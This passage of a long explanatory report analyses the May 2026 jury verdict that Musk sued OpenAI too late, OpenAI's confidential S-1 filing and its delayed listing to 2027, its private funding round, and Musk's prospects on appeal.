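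Each claim had its own cut-off. The periods and dates below come from Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, which describes the jury instructions. The defendants and answers come from Chakraborty's account of the form.

| Claim | Defendants | Musk sued on | Time allowed | Cut-off | Jury's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, the foundation | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 | Too late |
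| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman, the foundation, the company | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting the breach of trust | Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 | None |

The judge counted back three years from the federal complaint, which Musk filed on 5 August 2024, and not from his abandoned state lawsuit. That gave a date of 5 August 2021.

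The first cut-off, in August 2021, mattered most. If Musk had enough information before then to sue, both of his claims against OpenAI were late. If he had learned of the problem in early 2022, only the unjust enrichment claim would have failed, and the jury would have had to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. If it had found a breach, the judge would have considered whether to reverse the restructuring. Several news reports mentioned only the three-year limit and so left out this difference.

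### What Musk knew, and when

Some of OpenAI's best evidence concerned Musk's own decisions. His quarterly donations stopped in 2017. In March 2019 Altman sent him a draft press release announcing the for-profit subsidiary, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). In the part of his reply that the filing quotes, Musk did not object to the subsidiary, but asked Altman to "be explicit" that Musk had no financial interest in it. At trial Musk admitted that he had also received a term sheet for the subsidiary and had known about Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019.

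Then, in September 2020, Musk posted on Twitter: "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." This was probably the most damaging item, because the words were his own and he wrote them 11 months before the first cut-off. Someone who believes a large company has captured a charity he funded has at least a reason to investigate. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, returned to the post repeatedly. If it showed that Musk knew enough to sue, his three years to do so ended in September 2023, and his claim against Microsoft was more than a year late.

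Musk did not deny having seen these things, but argued that they had not yet amounted to a breach. He testified that a subsidiary with capped profits was compatible with the charity's purpose, and that neither the 2019 nor the 2021 deal with Microsoft had troubled him. He said it was Microsoft's $10 billion investment, announced in January 2023, that "stole the charity". In his closing argument, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, called that investment a "horse of a different color".

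Accounts differ on when Musk says he realised this. Law360 says late 2022 and FindLaw says 2022, while WIRED reports that he testified his concerns emerged only in 2023. The difference would not have affected the outcome, because late 2022 and 2023 both fall after the later of the two cut-offs for his claims against OpenAI.

It is less clear that the 2023 deal was a different kind of deal from the earlier ones. Daily Journal says Musk argued that it removed the caps on profit. But in December 2024 OpenAI was still proposing to remove those caps, so the 2023 deal cannot have removed them altogether. Law360 describes a more modest change, in which Microsoft got a larger and longer-term stake that grew by 20% a year, along with access to OpenAI's intellectual property. On that description, jurors could reasonably have seen the deal as a bigger version of something Musk had already complained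 about.

Musk's better argument was that Altman had reassured him. In 2019 Altman told him that investors in the subsidiary knew they "should never expect a profit", and after the September 2020 post Altman texted him that OpenAI was staying on its mission as a nonprofit. Subburam thinks these messages could have justified Musk's delay. They might have, if a reasonable person would have stopped asking questions after receiving them. Subburam's blog post was drafted partly with AI and takes its quotations from courtroom reporting.

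Musk's explanation for his inattention helped him less. Gerrit De Vynck, who covered the trial for The Washington Post, told Bennett and Holmes in *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that Musk said he was busy, was only partly following events and had read just the first page of some documents. Even if that might show that he did not know, it does little to show that he could not have known, because he had the documents and could have read the rest.

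Both sides had to be careful with this argument. OpenAI told the jury that Musk should have noticed a wrong years earlier, while also insisting that there had been none. Musk had to explain why nothing had alarmed him until much later, even though he accused Altman and Brockman of planning a for-profit company behind his back as early as 2017. OpenAI's position was easier to hold, because a defendant can argue that a claim would be late even if it were true.

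OpenAI had not always put so much emphasis on the argument that Musk sued too late. When it asked for judgment without a trial in October 2025, it made that argument against his fraud and unjust enrichment claims, but against the charitable trust claim it argued that he lacked standing and that no trust existed. Gonzalez Rogers twice declined to throw out claims as late before the trial. She considered it a disputed question of fact what Musk knew and when he learned it, and she left that question to the jury.

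The jury's answer on the verdict form shows only that the three-year period had run out. It does not identify the year in which Musk learned enough to start that period, or the evidence that persuaded the jurors. News accounts differ on the date. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, says the jurors found that Musk knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans "as early as 2021", while FindLaw says they concluded that he knew before 2021. Those plans were the earlier ones for a for-profit arm. Musk could not have been late in objecting to the restructuring of October 2025, which took place 14 months after he sued.

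### Why the Microsoft claim fell as well

The jury did not decide whether the claim against Microsoft was untimely, although Microsoft said it welcomed the jury's decision to dismiss the claims "as untimely". The jury skipped the questions on aiding and abetting, as the verdict form required, and the judge dismissed that claim along with the others.

Local News Matters reports that Musk's claim that Microsoft helped OpenAI breach a charitable trust failed because the underlying breach claim had failed. Daily Journal instead reports that the claim against Microsoft was itself filed too late. Chakraborty's account of the form supports the first explanation.

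Microsoft might well have won on timing if the jury had considered that question, given the September 2020 post. But the jury did not clear Microsoft of knowing about a breach. In January, Gonzalez Rogers found "considerable evidence raising a triable issue" about what Microsoft knew, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. Nobody has resolved that issue since.

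### The questions that went unanswered

The largest unanswered question is whether Musk's $38 million created a charitable trust. That depended on whether the gifts had a specific purpose. Gonzalez Rogers illustrated the term for the jurors with a donation to a hospital for research on a particular disease, rather than to the hospital generally.

Musk said he donated for a specific purpose, which was to develop AI safely and as open source, for humanity's benefit and nobody's enrichment. When Altman asked him for $30 million over five years in 2015, Musk replied that they needed to discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman described plans for a "pure play" nonprofit. OpenAI answered that the money came with no conditions, and pointed out in its October 2025 filing that its tax returns and audited accounts listed no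 restricted donations.

The exchange with Altman shows what Musk cared about, but it is weak evidence that he placed conditions on his donations. Developing AI safely for everyone is also close to the charity's entire purpose, so a gift for that purpose looks more like a general donation than one restricted to a specific use. OpenAI probably had the stronger argument, but there was still a real dispute. At a hearing in January, the judge had said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders gave assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure, according to Scarcella (2026).

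If there was a trust, the jury would next have had to decide whether OpenAI breached it. Musk's lawyers relied on the 2023 Microsoft deal and on what insiders had gained. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, had a stake worth about $7 billion. Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies, including the energy firm Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras, that had since signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. The defence replied that the foundation's stake was worth roughly $200 billion, which made the foundation one of the richest charities in the world. That is a strong answer to the charge that the founders emptied the charity, but a weaker one to the charge that they changed its purpose.

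The jury also did not decide two of OpenAI's defences. One was laches, an unreasonable delay in suing that harms the defendant. The other was "unclean hands", the argument that Musk did not deserve a remedy because of his own conduct, such as trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business.

The jury was not asked to decide separately whether the restructuring was lawful. Musk had asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to reverse it as a remedy, but she never reached the question of remedies. The trial also did not test whether OpenAI develops AI safely, because she excluded most evidence on that subject.

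### Whom the ruling binds

The ruling binds Musk and his co-plaintiffs, the OpenAI defendants, and Microsoft. Refiling the three claims would not help Musk, because the deadlines would still have passed. But the judge had set aside his other claims in the lawsuit for later, and OpenAI had counterclaims against him. Law360's description of the verdict as the end of the dispute was therefore premature, even without an appeal.

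The attorneys general of California and Delaware were not parties to the case, and what Musk knew in 2020 does not affect whether they can act over the charity's assets or enforce the conditions they negotiated.

The judge agreed that one donor had missed a deadline, but she made no finding that OpenAI's structure was lawful. De Vynck suggested that OpenAI could now tell its critics that "a judge signed off on our situation", but that claim would be wrong.

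### Reactions on the day

WIRED reported that OpenAI's lawyers hugged in the courtroom, and *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) cites a WIRED reporter's account of cheers and clapping. Cull (2026) photographed Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, listening at the press conference outside the courthouse.

Savitt told reporters that the verdict was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one". He said Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor he could not beat in the market. Savitt was right that the jury had decided something of substance. The two sides had given conflicting accounts of what Musk knew, and the jurors rejected his after hearing him testify. But they did not have to decide why he had waited, and they never reached the questions on laches and unclean hands, which would have brought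 them closer to his conduct and motives. Savitt also said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", which goes far beyond the jury's two answers about timing. According to Local News Matters, he accepted that the verdict left open whether OpenAI had stayed true to its mission.

Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal. In posts on X, he described Gonzalez Rogers as an activist judge who had used the jury as a "fig leaf". *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (Taha, 2026) reports that he also accused her of handing out "a free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet". But the limitation period does not start until a donor has reason to suspect looting, so keeping it quiet would not make the claim expire. Musk lost because the jury thought he had been given enough warning. WIRED notes that the ruling sets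 no formal legal precedent.

Musk was more accurate in saying that nobody had ruled on the merits, meaning whether OpenAI did what he alleged and was liable for it. But he also claimed that the only question left was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, and no court has found that they did. Molo was more careful, telling Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust" and that he thought the evidence of a breach was strong. Another of Musk's lawyers, Marc Toberoff, warned that founders would now see a "brand new formula for Silicon Valley", in which they start a nonprofit and then get rich from an attached business.

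People with no stake in the result also regretted it. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that "the whole thing ended on a calendar" without answering any of the questions the trial was supposed to answer. Semafor's technology editor said that "everybody lost", because the proceedings had exposed embarrassing emails, texts and diary entries. Gonzalez Rogers, however, told the lawyers that the issue was important and that a trial had been needed "to bring clarity". The trial did much more to clarify what Musk knew than what OpenAI owed to the public.

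### Did the verdict clear the way for a listing?

Most press coverage linked the verdict to OpenAI's plans to sell shares. *OpenAI defeats Musk's lawsuit, removes obstacle to IPO*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, said the result simplified the path to an offering that could value the business at $1 trillion. Goldman wrote that the verdict "could clear the way", and Semafor wrote that it "paves the way". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) said the company was still on track for one of the largest offerings ever.

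Analysts were more emphatic. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush said in *Instant View* (Babu, 2026) that the verdict removed a "$134 billion overhang", a risk that lowers what investors will pay, and that the lawsuit was now a "nothing impact" for OpenAI. In the same article, Rubinowitz called the case "the single largest legal threat" to a listing and expected filing activity to speed up within 30 to 60 days.

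The verdict reduced the legal risk to OpenAI's listing but did not remove it. On 17 May a federal judge might have been weeks away from reversing the transaction that created the company's stock. After the verdict, that could happen only if an appeals court first overturned the ruling on timing. Musk would then have to prove both a trust and a breach, and persuade a judge to choose the most drastic remedy he had asked for. OpenAI would still have to describe the case in its S-1, but it could describe a win under appeal instead of a trial with an unknown result.

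Betting odds give a rough idea of how much risk the verdict removed. On 15 May, the Friday before the verdict, the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi put Musk's chance of winning at 31% and 17%, according to Local News Matters. If a win had brought Musk the full $134 billion, those odds would put the expected cost at $23 billion to $42 billion, or about 3% to 5% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. This is almost certainly too high, given the weaknesses of the $134 billion figure. The betting was also thin, at about $1.6 million in total, and neither market offered odds on a reversal of the restructuring.

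Legal obstacles to a listing remained on the day of the verdict, so Rubinowitz's "largest" is more accurate than Ives's "nothing". Musk's lawyers had already announced an appeal, and his remaining claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. So was a separate lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. A San Francisco judge dismissed that suit in mid-June, as Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. OpenAI also faced copyright suits and claims over harm to users, and it still had to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation consented to a change of control. None of these threatened the validity of the company's shares as directly as Musk's request had.

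Several witnesses testified that Altman was a liar. De Vynck expected this to matter little to investors, since OpenAI's main backers support Altman and are making money. Rubinowitz was more concerned about the documents, which he called the worst evidence there is about OpenAI's governance and which are now permanently public. The trial may also have made future lawsuits easier to bring, because a state attorney general or shareholder who wanted to challenge how the company is run could start from Brockman's diary and three weeks of sworn testimony, without first having to fight OpenAI for them.

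## The listing after the verdict: from a confidential filing to a 2027 date

OpenAI announced its first formal step towards a listing on 8 June 2026, three weeks after the verdict. It was then preparing to sell shares as early as the autumn. By the start of December it had not published a prospectus, and the Financial Times reported that the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. The explanations for the delay concern price, losses, rivals and safety, and hardly any mention lawsuits.

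### The filing of 8 June

In a brief announcement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI said it had recently sent a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and expected the news to leak. It had not decided when to list and warned that "it may be a while", because some things it wanted to do, which it did not name, would probably be easier as a private company.

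OpenAI's notice was brief partly because of US law. Promoting a company's shares before it publishes its registration statement can count as an illegal offer to sell them. OpenAI relied on Rule 135, which permits a bare notice that an offering may come. Readers therefore can't infer anything about its plans from the fact that it didn't give the size or price of the sale.

Altman gave his staff slightly more detail that week, telling them to expect a listing "within the next year", according to The News International's *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. A listing in the first half of 2027 would still roughly fit that timeline.

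Press reports linked the filing to the verdict. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the win over Musk as clearing the way. OpenAI did file after the verdict, but it almost certainly began the work while Musk's case was pending, because an S-1 usually takes months to prepare. It also had a competitive reason to file in early June, since Anthropic had disclosed on 1 June that it was moving towards a listing, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, was already marketing its shares.

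### What a confidential draft commits the company to

Filing a confidential draft does not commit OpenAI to selling any shares. The company can revise the draft, leave it for a year or abandon it. The draft also does not need the signatures or auditor's consent that a public registration statement requires.

Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, the company must confirm in a cover letter for the private review that it will publish its registration statement and earlier drafts at least 15 days before any road show. A road show is a series of meetings at which executives and bankers pitch the shares to investors. If there is no road show, the company must publish the documents at least 15 days before the date it wants the registration to take effect.

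A public S-1 will therefore be the first dependable sign that OpenAI is close to listing. If it listed on 30 June 2027 after a two-week road show, it would have to publish the S-1 by about 1 June. It must also publish the earlier drafts, which will show how it described Musk's lawsuit soon after the verdict and whether it later changed the wording. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the SEC releases its comment letters and the company's replies no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, by which time the first buyers will already own their shares.

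A company of OpenAI's size could not always file confidentially. JD Supra, a legal publishing service, explains that a 2012 law reserved confidential drafts for companies that generally had less than $1 billion in annual revenue, and that the SEC opened the process to larger ones in 2017. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that the 2012 law's confidentiality does not cover these larger companies, and advises them to ask the SEC separately for confidential treatment.

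### Liability once the shares are sold

The legal risk rises sharply when the registration takes effect and the company sells shares. Buyers can then sue over falsehoods and omissions in the S-1 under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, and early buyers do not have to show that they read the document. The company has almost no defence if the S-1 was wrong. Its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that underwrote the sale are also liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

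Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offering price. Suppose OpenAI sold $50 billion of shares, the price dropped 20%, and half of that drop was due to something the S-1 had concealed. Buyers could recover up to $5 billion. The defendants would have to prove that the other half of the drop had a different cause. Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the problem or should have, and no more than three years after the offering.

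In October 2025 nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and any who still did at the listing would be exposed to personal liability. A separate section of the 1933 Act extends liability to whoever controls the company, unless they had no reason to know of the problem. Because the foundation appoints the company's directors, a disappointed shareholder could well sue the foundation too.

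This liability also limits how OpenAI can describe its court cases. Telling investors that the May verdict upheld its structure would be false, because the jury answered only two questions about timing. Forecasts are also risky, because the federal law that protects many forward-looking statements by public companies from lawsuits excludes those made in an IPO. Companies therefore tend to leave projections out of the prospectus. Some of the rules for offerings may change before OpenAI lists. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting*, proposals on which the SEC took comments until July 2026 could affect offerings as early as 2027 if it adopts them.

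Investors who buy privately have less protection. They cannot sue under Section 11, and to win a securities fraud claim, they would have to prove that OpenAI misled them knowingly or recklessly. OpenAI can show them revenue forecasts that it would probably leave out of an S-1.

### How 2026 became 2027

In late June, less than a month after the filing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027 instead of the autumn. According to Quartz's summary of the report, advisers gave Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at a valuation of $1 trillion and listing sooner for less, and he refused to go below $1 trillion.

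Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had reportedly preferred 2027 all along. On 19 August she told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Listing sooner would depend on the business continuing to grow fast. She played down the listing as "another fundraise", according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026).

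On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that because of "everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Asked to choose between 2026 and 2027, he answered, "I would say not 2026." *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes this as the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026, and adds that the listing might come later than 2027.

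Brockman was more optimistic on 4 November. He told a Wall Street Journal conference that he believed OpenAI would be ready in 2027, and said yes when asked whether it could list that year. The Financial Times first reported a narrower window, the first half of 2027, on 1 December. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, relays that report and presents the move to that window as a result of Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November. The debut cannot be why OpenAI missed 2026, since Altman had ruled that year out ten weeks earlier, but it may have affected which part of 2027 OpenAI chose.

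### Price and SpaceX's shares

In June, Altman's $1 trillion target appeared to be the main reason for waiting to go public, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. The article compares the target with a previous private valuation of $730 billion, which leaves out the $122 billion that investors committed in the March funding round. Including that money, the valuation was $852 billion, and the target was about 17% higher.

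By September, the $1 trillion target was a much weaker explanation for the delay. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors had offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. If reaching $1 trillion had been the only obstacle, OpenAI could have revived its plan for 2026. But public investors might not pay as much as private ones offered, and Altman may also have raised his minimum.

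SpaceX's June offering gave the advisers a reason to warn that small investors might not want OpenAI's shares at the price Altman had in mind. The offering raised more than $85 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, a record at the time. The shares climbed to $202, then fell 24% to $153 within about a week. That drop was reasonable evidence for caution that summer, but it was measured from a brief peak, so it does not show that people who bought in the offering lost money. Investors were still buying large listings in November, when they put more than $100 billion into Anthropic's.

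### Losses, computing bills and Anthropic

OpenAI's finances are a better explanation, because doubts about them began before the verdict and continued after every other reason had changed. PitchBook (2026) had already argued in April that investors would need several more quarters of results.

In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, an operating loss of about $21 billion. Its net loss was $38.5 billion because of roughly $17.6 billion in items outside its ordinary costs. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating loss was about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. At that rate, its annual operating loss would be more than twice that of 2025.

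Revenue was growing quickly too. OpenAI told investors to expect $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is 2.7 times its 2025 revenue, a little short of the tripling it had hoped for earlier in the year. To reach the 2027 figure, it would then have to triple its revenue in a year. OpenAI also said that annualised revenue rose by more than 70% in the third quarter. Annualised revenue is normally a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year, so it includes money that has not yet come in. Kitson reports that critics found OpenAI's annualised figures ambiguous.

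How much OpenAI has promised to spend on computing is less clear. Quartz puts the commitment at roughly $600 billion through 2030, while PitchBook counted more than $1.15 trillion and treated it as fixed. Kitson mentions complaints that OpenAI's spending commitments are non-binding. Non-binding commitments would be much less dangerous to shareholders than fixed ones, though suppliers couldn't rely on them. The S-1 should help settle this, since OpenAI will have to describe its important contracts and what it owes under them.

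None of this forced OpenAI to list quickly, and its finances gave it a reason to wait. Radar Digital cites a report that OpenAI might use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The $122 billion round in March would cover both years if all of the committed money arrives. Friar told staff that the round gave OpenAI flexibility on timing.

Anthropic's results made OpenAI's wait to list more uncomfortable. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, when it also made a small operating profit. Friar told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first, because "we are running our own race". In the third quarter Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, about one twenty-fourth of OpenAI's. The ratio is approximate because the Anthropic figure comes from a prospectus and the OpenAI figure from journalists' sources, but OpenAI's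 loss would still be larger after any plausible correction.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that $2 trillion had first been expected. The lower figure worried OpenAI's investors, some of whom thought OpenAI suffered most from it. Demand for Anthropic's shares was still strong. Its bankers used their full option to buy 147 million extra shares, according to news linked from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Banks normally do this only when a stock trades above its offering price. The listing therefore showed that the public would buy shares in an AI company at a very high valuation. It also gave investors a rival's audited accounts to compare with OpenAI's, as PitchBook had expected.

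There is little evidence that competition from Google caused the delay. Reports on OpenAI's timing focus on Anthropic, and Kitson mentions Google only as one of several large companies hurt by doubts about the returns on AI spending. An earlier worry about competition also faded. In June, The Decoder described ChatGPT's user numbers as stalled at around 900 million, but by December OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying subscribers.

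### Safety as a reason to wait

Altman's own explanation, the only one that did not concern money, was that OpenAI had work to do on safety and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. A few days before his interview, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and written that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Calls to slow AI development followed.

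A sensible argument for this is that a company that might have to hold back a product or spend heavily on precautions can do so more easily without public shareholders watching its quarterly results. OpenAI had also said in June, well before Coxon resigned, that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

But the dates do not support safety as the original cause of the delay. The New York Times had reported the likely delay in June, and Friar had given staff the 2027 date in August. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepts that the safety fears are valid but wonders whether it is "easier to talk about apocalyptic fears of the future than concerns of the present". The most awkward comparison for Altman is Anthropic, which Coxon had just left and which went public ten weeks later. Safety may have persuaded Altman to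 rule out 2026, but by then a listing that year was already unlikely.

### Lawsuits and SoftBank's shares

Neither Quartz nor The Decoder lists litigation among the reasons for the delay, and Altman, Friar and Brockman did not cite it in their public or reported remarks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027*, an earlier account of the disagreement between Friar and Altman, comes closest to doing so. Its introduction mentions "legal challenges" alongside OpenAI's financial commitments, and it later mentions the fight with Musk, but the worry it attributes to Friar is the $600 billion computing bill. The article also wrongly dates the restructuring to 2026.

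Lawsuits may still have played a part. Executives preparing an offering have good reason not to discuss legal weaknesses in public, and The New York Times's sources may have known little about the lawyers' advice. But the reasons people gave are enough to explain the delay, and the June reports mention Musk because of SpaceX's share price. The verdict removed a threat that might have stopped a listing altogether, but it did not make listing in 2026 attractive.

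Shares in SoftBank, which had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI, fell by more than 12% on the Friday after the report, according to Quartz, or by 13%, according to The Decoder. The fall may reflect how much investors cared about the delay, but neither article gives a figure for the shares' response to the verdict to compare it with. The verdict came on a Monday morning in California, when the Tokyo market was closed, so the shares could first respond there on Tuesday 19 May.

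Even with that figure, the comparison could mislead, because share prices respond to surprises. Prediction markets had given Musk only a 17% to 31% chance of winning, so investors already largely expected OpenAI's victory. If a Musk win would have cut SoftBank's value by 20%, and the share price already reflected those odds, SoftBank would have risen by only about 4% to 7% when he lost. That rise would look small beside a 12% fall, even though investors in this example considered an OpenAI loss in court the worse outcome.

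SoftBank also had reasons to want an early listing. It had taken out a $40 billion bridge loan to pay for its OpenAI investment, and the loan was due in March 2027, possibly before OpenAI's shares were listed. Hiroki Takei, a strategist at the Japanese bank Resona Holdings, said an IPO would put a market price on a large part of SoftBank's holdings and reduce the discount at which SoftBank's own shares trade. The fall in SoftBank's share price is good evidence that the delay hurt SoftBank, but much weaker evidence of what investors thought OpenAI was worth.

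### Private money in the meantime

While it waited to list, OpenAI went back to private investors for money. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, reports that the company wanted the money partly for infrastructure and partly as a cushion in case the 2027 listing was also delayed. It hoped to finish the funding round before Anthropic listed, but did not.

| 2026 | Value put on OpenAI | Where the figure comes from |
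|---|---|---|
| March | $852 billion | Funding round with $122 billion committed |
| June | $1 trillion | Altman's reported minimum for a listing |
| Mid-September | $1.2 trillion or $1.5 trillion | Investors' offer; OpenAI's own view |
| September | At least $1.4 trillion | Target for a $30 billion round |
| End of October | $1.25 trillion | Revised target for a round of up to $20 billion |

The cut came in a bad week for AI stocks. Citing the Financial Times, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that OpenAI had given investors until Friday 30 October to commit, and that some reduced their planned investments. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) says that CNBC confirmed the smaller target, and that investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round with the investment firm Coatue. The $1.25 trillion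 valuation includes the new money, so $20 billion would buy 1.6% of the company.

OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November, according to Bloomberg reporting that Radar Digital cites. It had more trouble raising the remaining $9 billion and extended the deadline. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Some backers were annoyed that OpenAI had presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them. SoftBank and the venture capital firm Sequoia were still expected to contribute.

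The difficulty is easy to exaggerate, since even the reduced valuation is 47% higher than March's and few companies have ever raised $11 billion privately in a single round. But the round is a poor substitute for a listing, because it would bring in at most about a fifth of what Anthropic raised and half of the cash OpenAI may use up in 2027. OpenAI could borrow instead, though Kitson notes that it has no official credit rating, which makes affordable loans difficult to get. Friar told the Associated Press in April that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", and that remains the strongest reason for OpenAI to list.

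In early December the funding round was still open. Some analysts thought OpenAI might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless markets improved, which would be awkward to explain to those who had already invested.

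## Musk's appeal and the other cases between him and OpenAI

When OpenAI publishes its S-1, it will probably have to describe five disputes with Musk or his companies. Only his promised appeal could revive the request to reverse the restructuring. The other four mostly concern money and commercial deals.

| Dispute | Court | Latest known stage | What the side suing could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's charity claims | Oakland, then the Ninth Circuit if he appeals | Judge dismissed them on 18 May 2026; unclear whether Musk has appealed | Another chance to prove his case and have the restructuring reversed |
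| Antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft | Oakland | On hold from April 2025; a July 2026 order may revive them | Triple damages, limits on the partnership |
| OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk | Oakland | Survived Musk's attempt to dismiss them in August 2025 | Damages, an order restraining Musk |
| xAI's trade-secret suit | San Francisco, then the Ninth Circuit | Judge dismissed it on 15 June 2026; xAI has appealed | Damages, a ban on using the secrets |
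| X and xAI's antitrust suit over the iPhone | Fort Worth, Texas | Apple settled in September 2026; OpenAI remains a defendant | Triple damages, limits on OpenAI's deal with Apple |

### Has Musk appealed?

On the day of the verdict, Musk wrote on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. The Decoder (2026) used the word "appeals" in a headline, but the article reports only his announcement. As of mid-November, OpenAI's web page about its disputes with Musk listed his defeats and mentioned no appeal.

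That page also says "the court has affirmed" the verdict. This almost certainly refers to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the jury's finding the same day, rather than to an appeals court. The Ninth Circuit rarely decides a case of this size within six months.

The rules on appeals may explain the uncertainty. The losing side in a federal civil case normally has 30 days to appeal after the court enters final judgment, which formally ends the case. A ruling that decides only some of the claims usually isn't final unless the judge enters a separate judgment on those claims. Musk's antitrust claims were still before Gonzalez Rogers in July. Unless she entered a separate judgment on the charity claims, Musk's 30 days have probably not started, and he may have to wait until the rest of the case is over to appeal. If she did enter one soon after the verdict, his deadline probably passed during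 the summer.

A long wait would be awkward for OpenAI, because when it sold its shares it would have to warn investors about an appeal that had not begun. OpenAI might therefore prefer an early judgment on the charity claims, even though that would let Musk appeal sooner.

### Why the finding on timing would be hard to overturn

Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because timing is a question of fact, according to DW. Appeals judges work from the trial record instead of hearing witnesses, and they can set aside a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is clearly wrong. If the evidence supports two reasonable conclusions, the trial judge's choice stands. Musk testified about what he had known and when, and neither the jury nor the judge accepted his account. Appeals courts are especially reluctant to overturn a decision about whether to believe a witness.

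Because the jury was advisory, the Ninth Circuit would review the judge's own finding. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* reports that experts say judges use advisory juries as a "reality check" in "socially explosive" disputes. Federal rules still require the judge to set out her own findings of fact. She promised only a brief written ruling. If the Ninth Circuit found it not detailed enough, it could send the case back for a fuller explanation, which would delay a final outcome for OpenAI but would not make Musk the winner.

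Musk would have a better chance if he could show a legal error, because appeals judges decide questions of law for themselves. In the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, legal academics expect an appeal to depend on a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. That example would not help Musk much, because Gonzalez Rogers treated it as a question of fact and left it to the jury. He would do better to challenge the legal rules she told the jury to apply.

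Musk's most promising argument probably concerns Microsoft's $10 billion investment. California courts sometimes apply a separate filing deadline to each wrong in a series. If that rule applied here, what Musk knew in 2020 would not bar a claim about a deal announced in January 2023, 19 months before he sued. On the verdict form, jurors decided only whether each claim as a whole was late. Musk could argue that they should have considered the 2023 deal separately.

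A mistake in instructing an advisory jury isn't enough for a reversal, because the judge makes the final decision. Musk would have to show that the judge made the same mistake, which might not be hard, since she adopted the jury's answers at once. He would also need to have objected at trial, because appeals courts usually refuse to consider new arguments.

Musk could also cite Altman's reassurances. In some trust cases, California's limitation period starts only when the trustee openly rejects the trust, because its beneficiaries are entitled to rely on the trustee until then. But Musk was a donor, and the charity was meant to benefit the public, so the rule might not apply to him.

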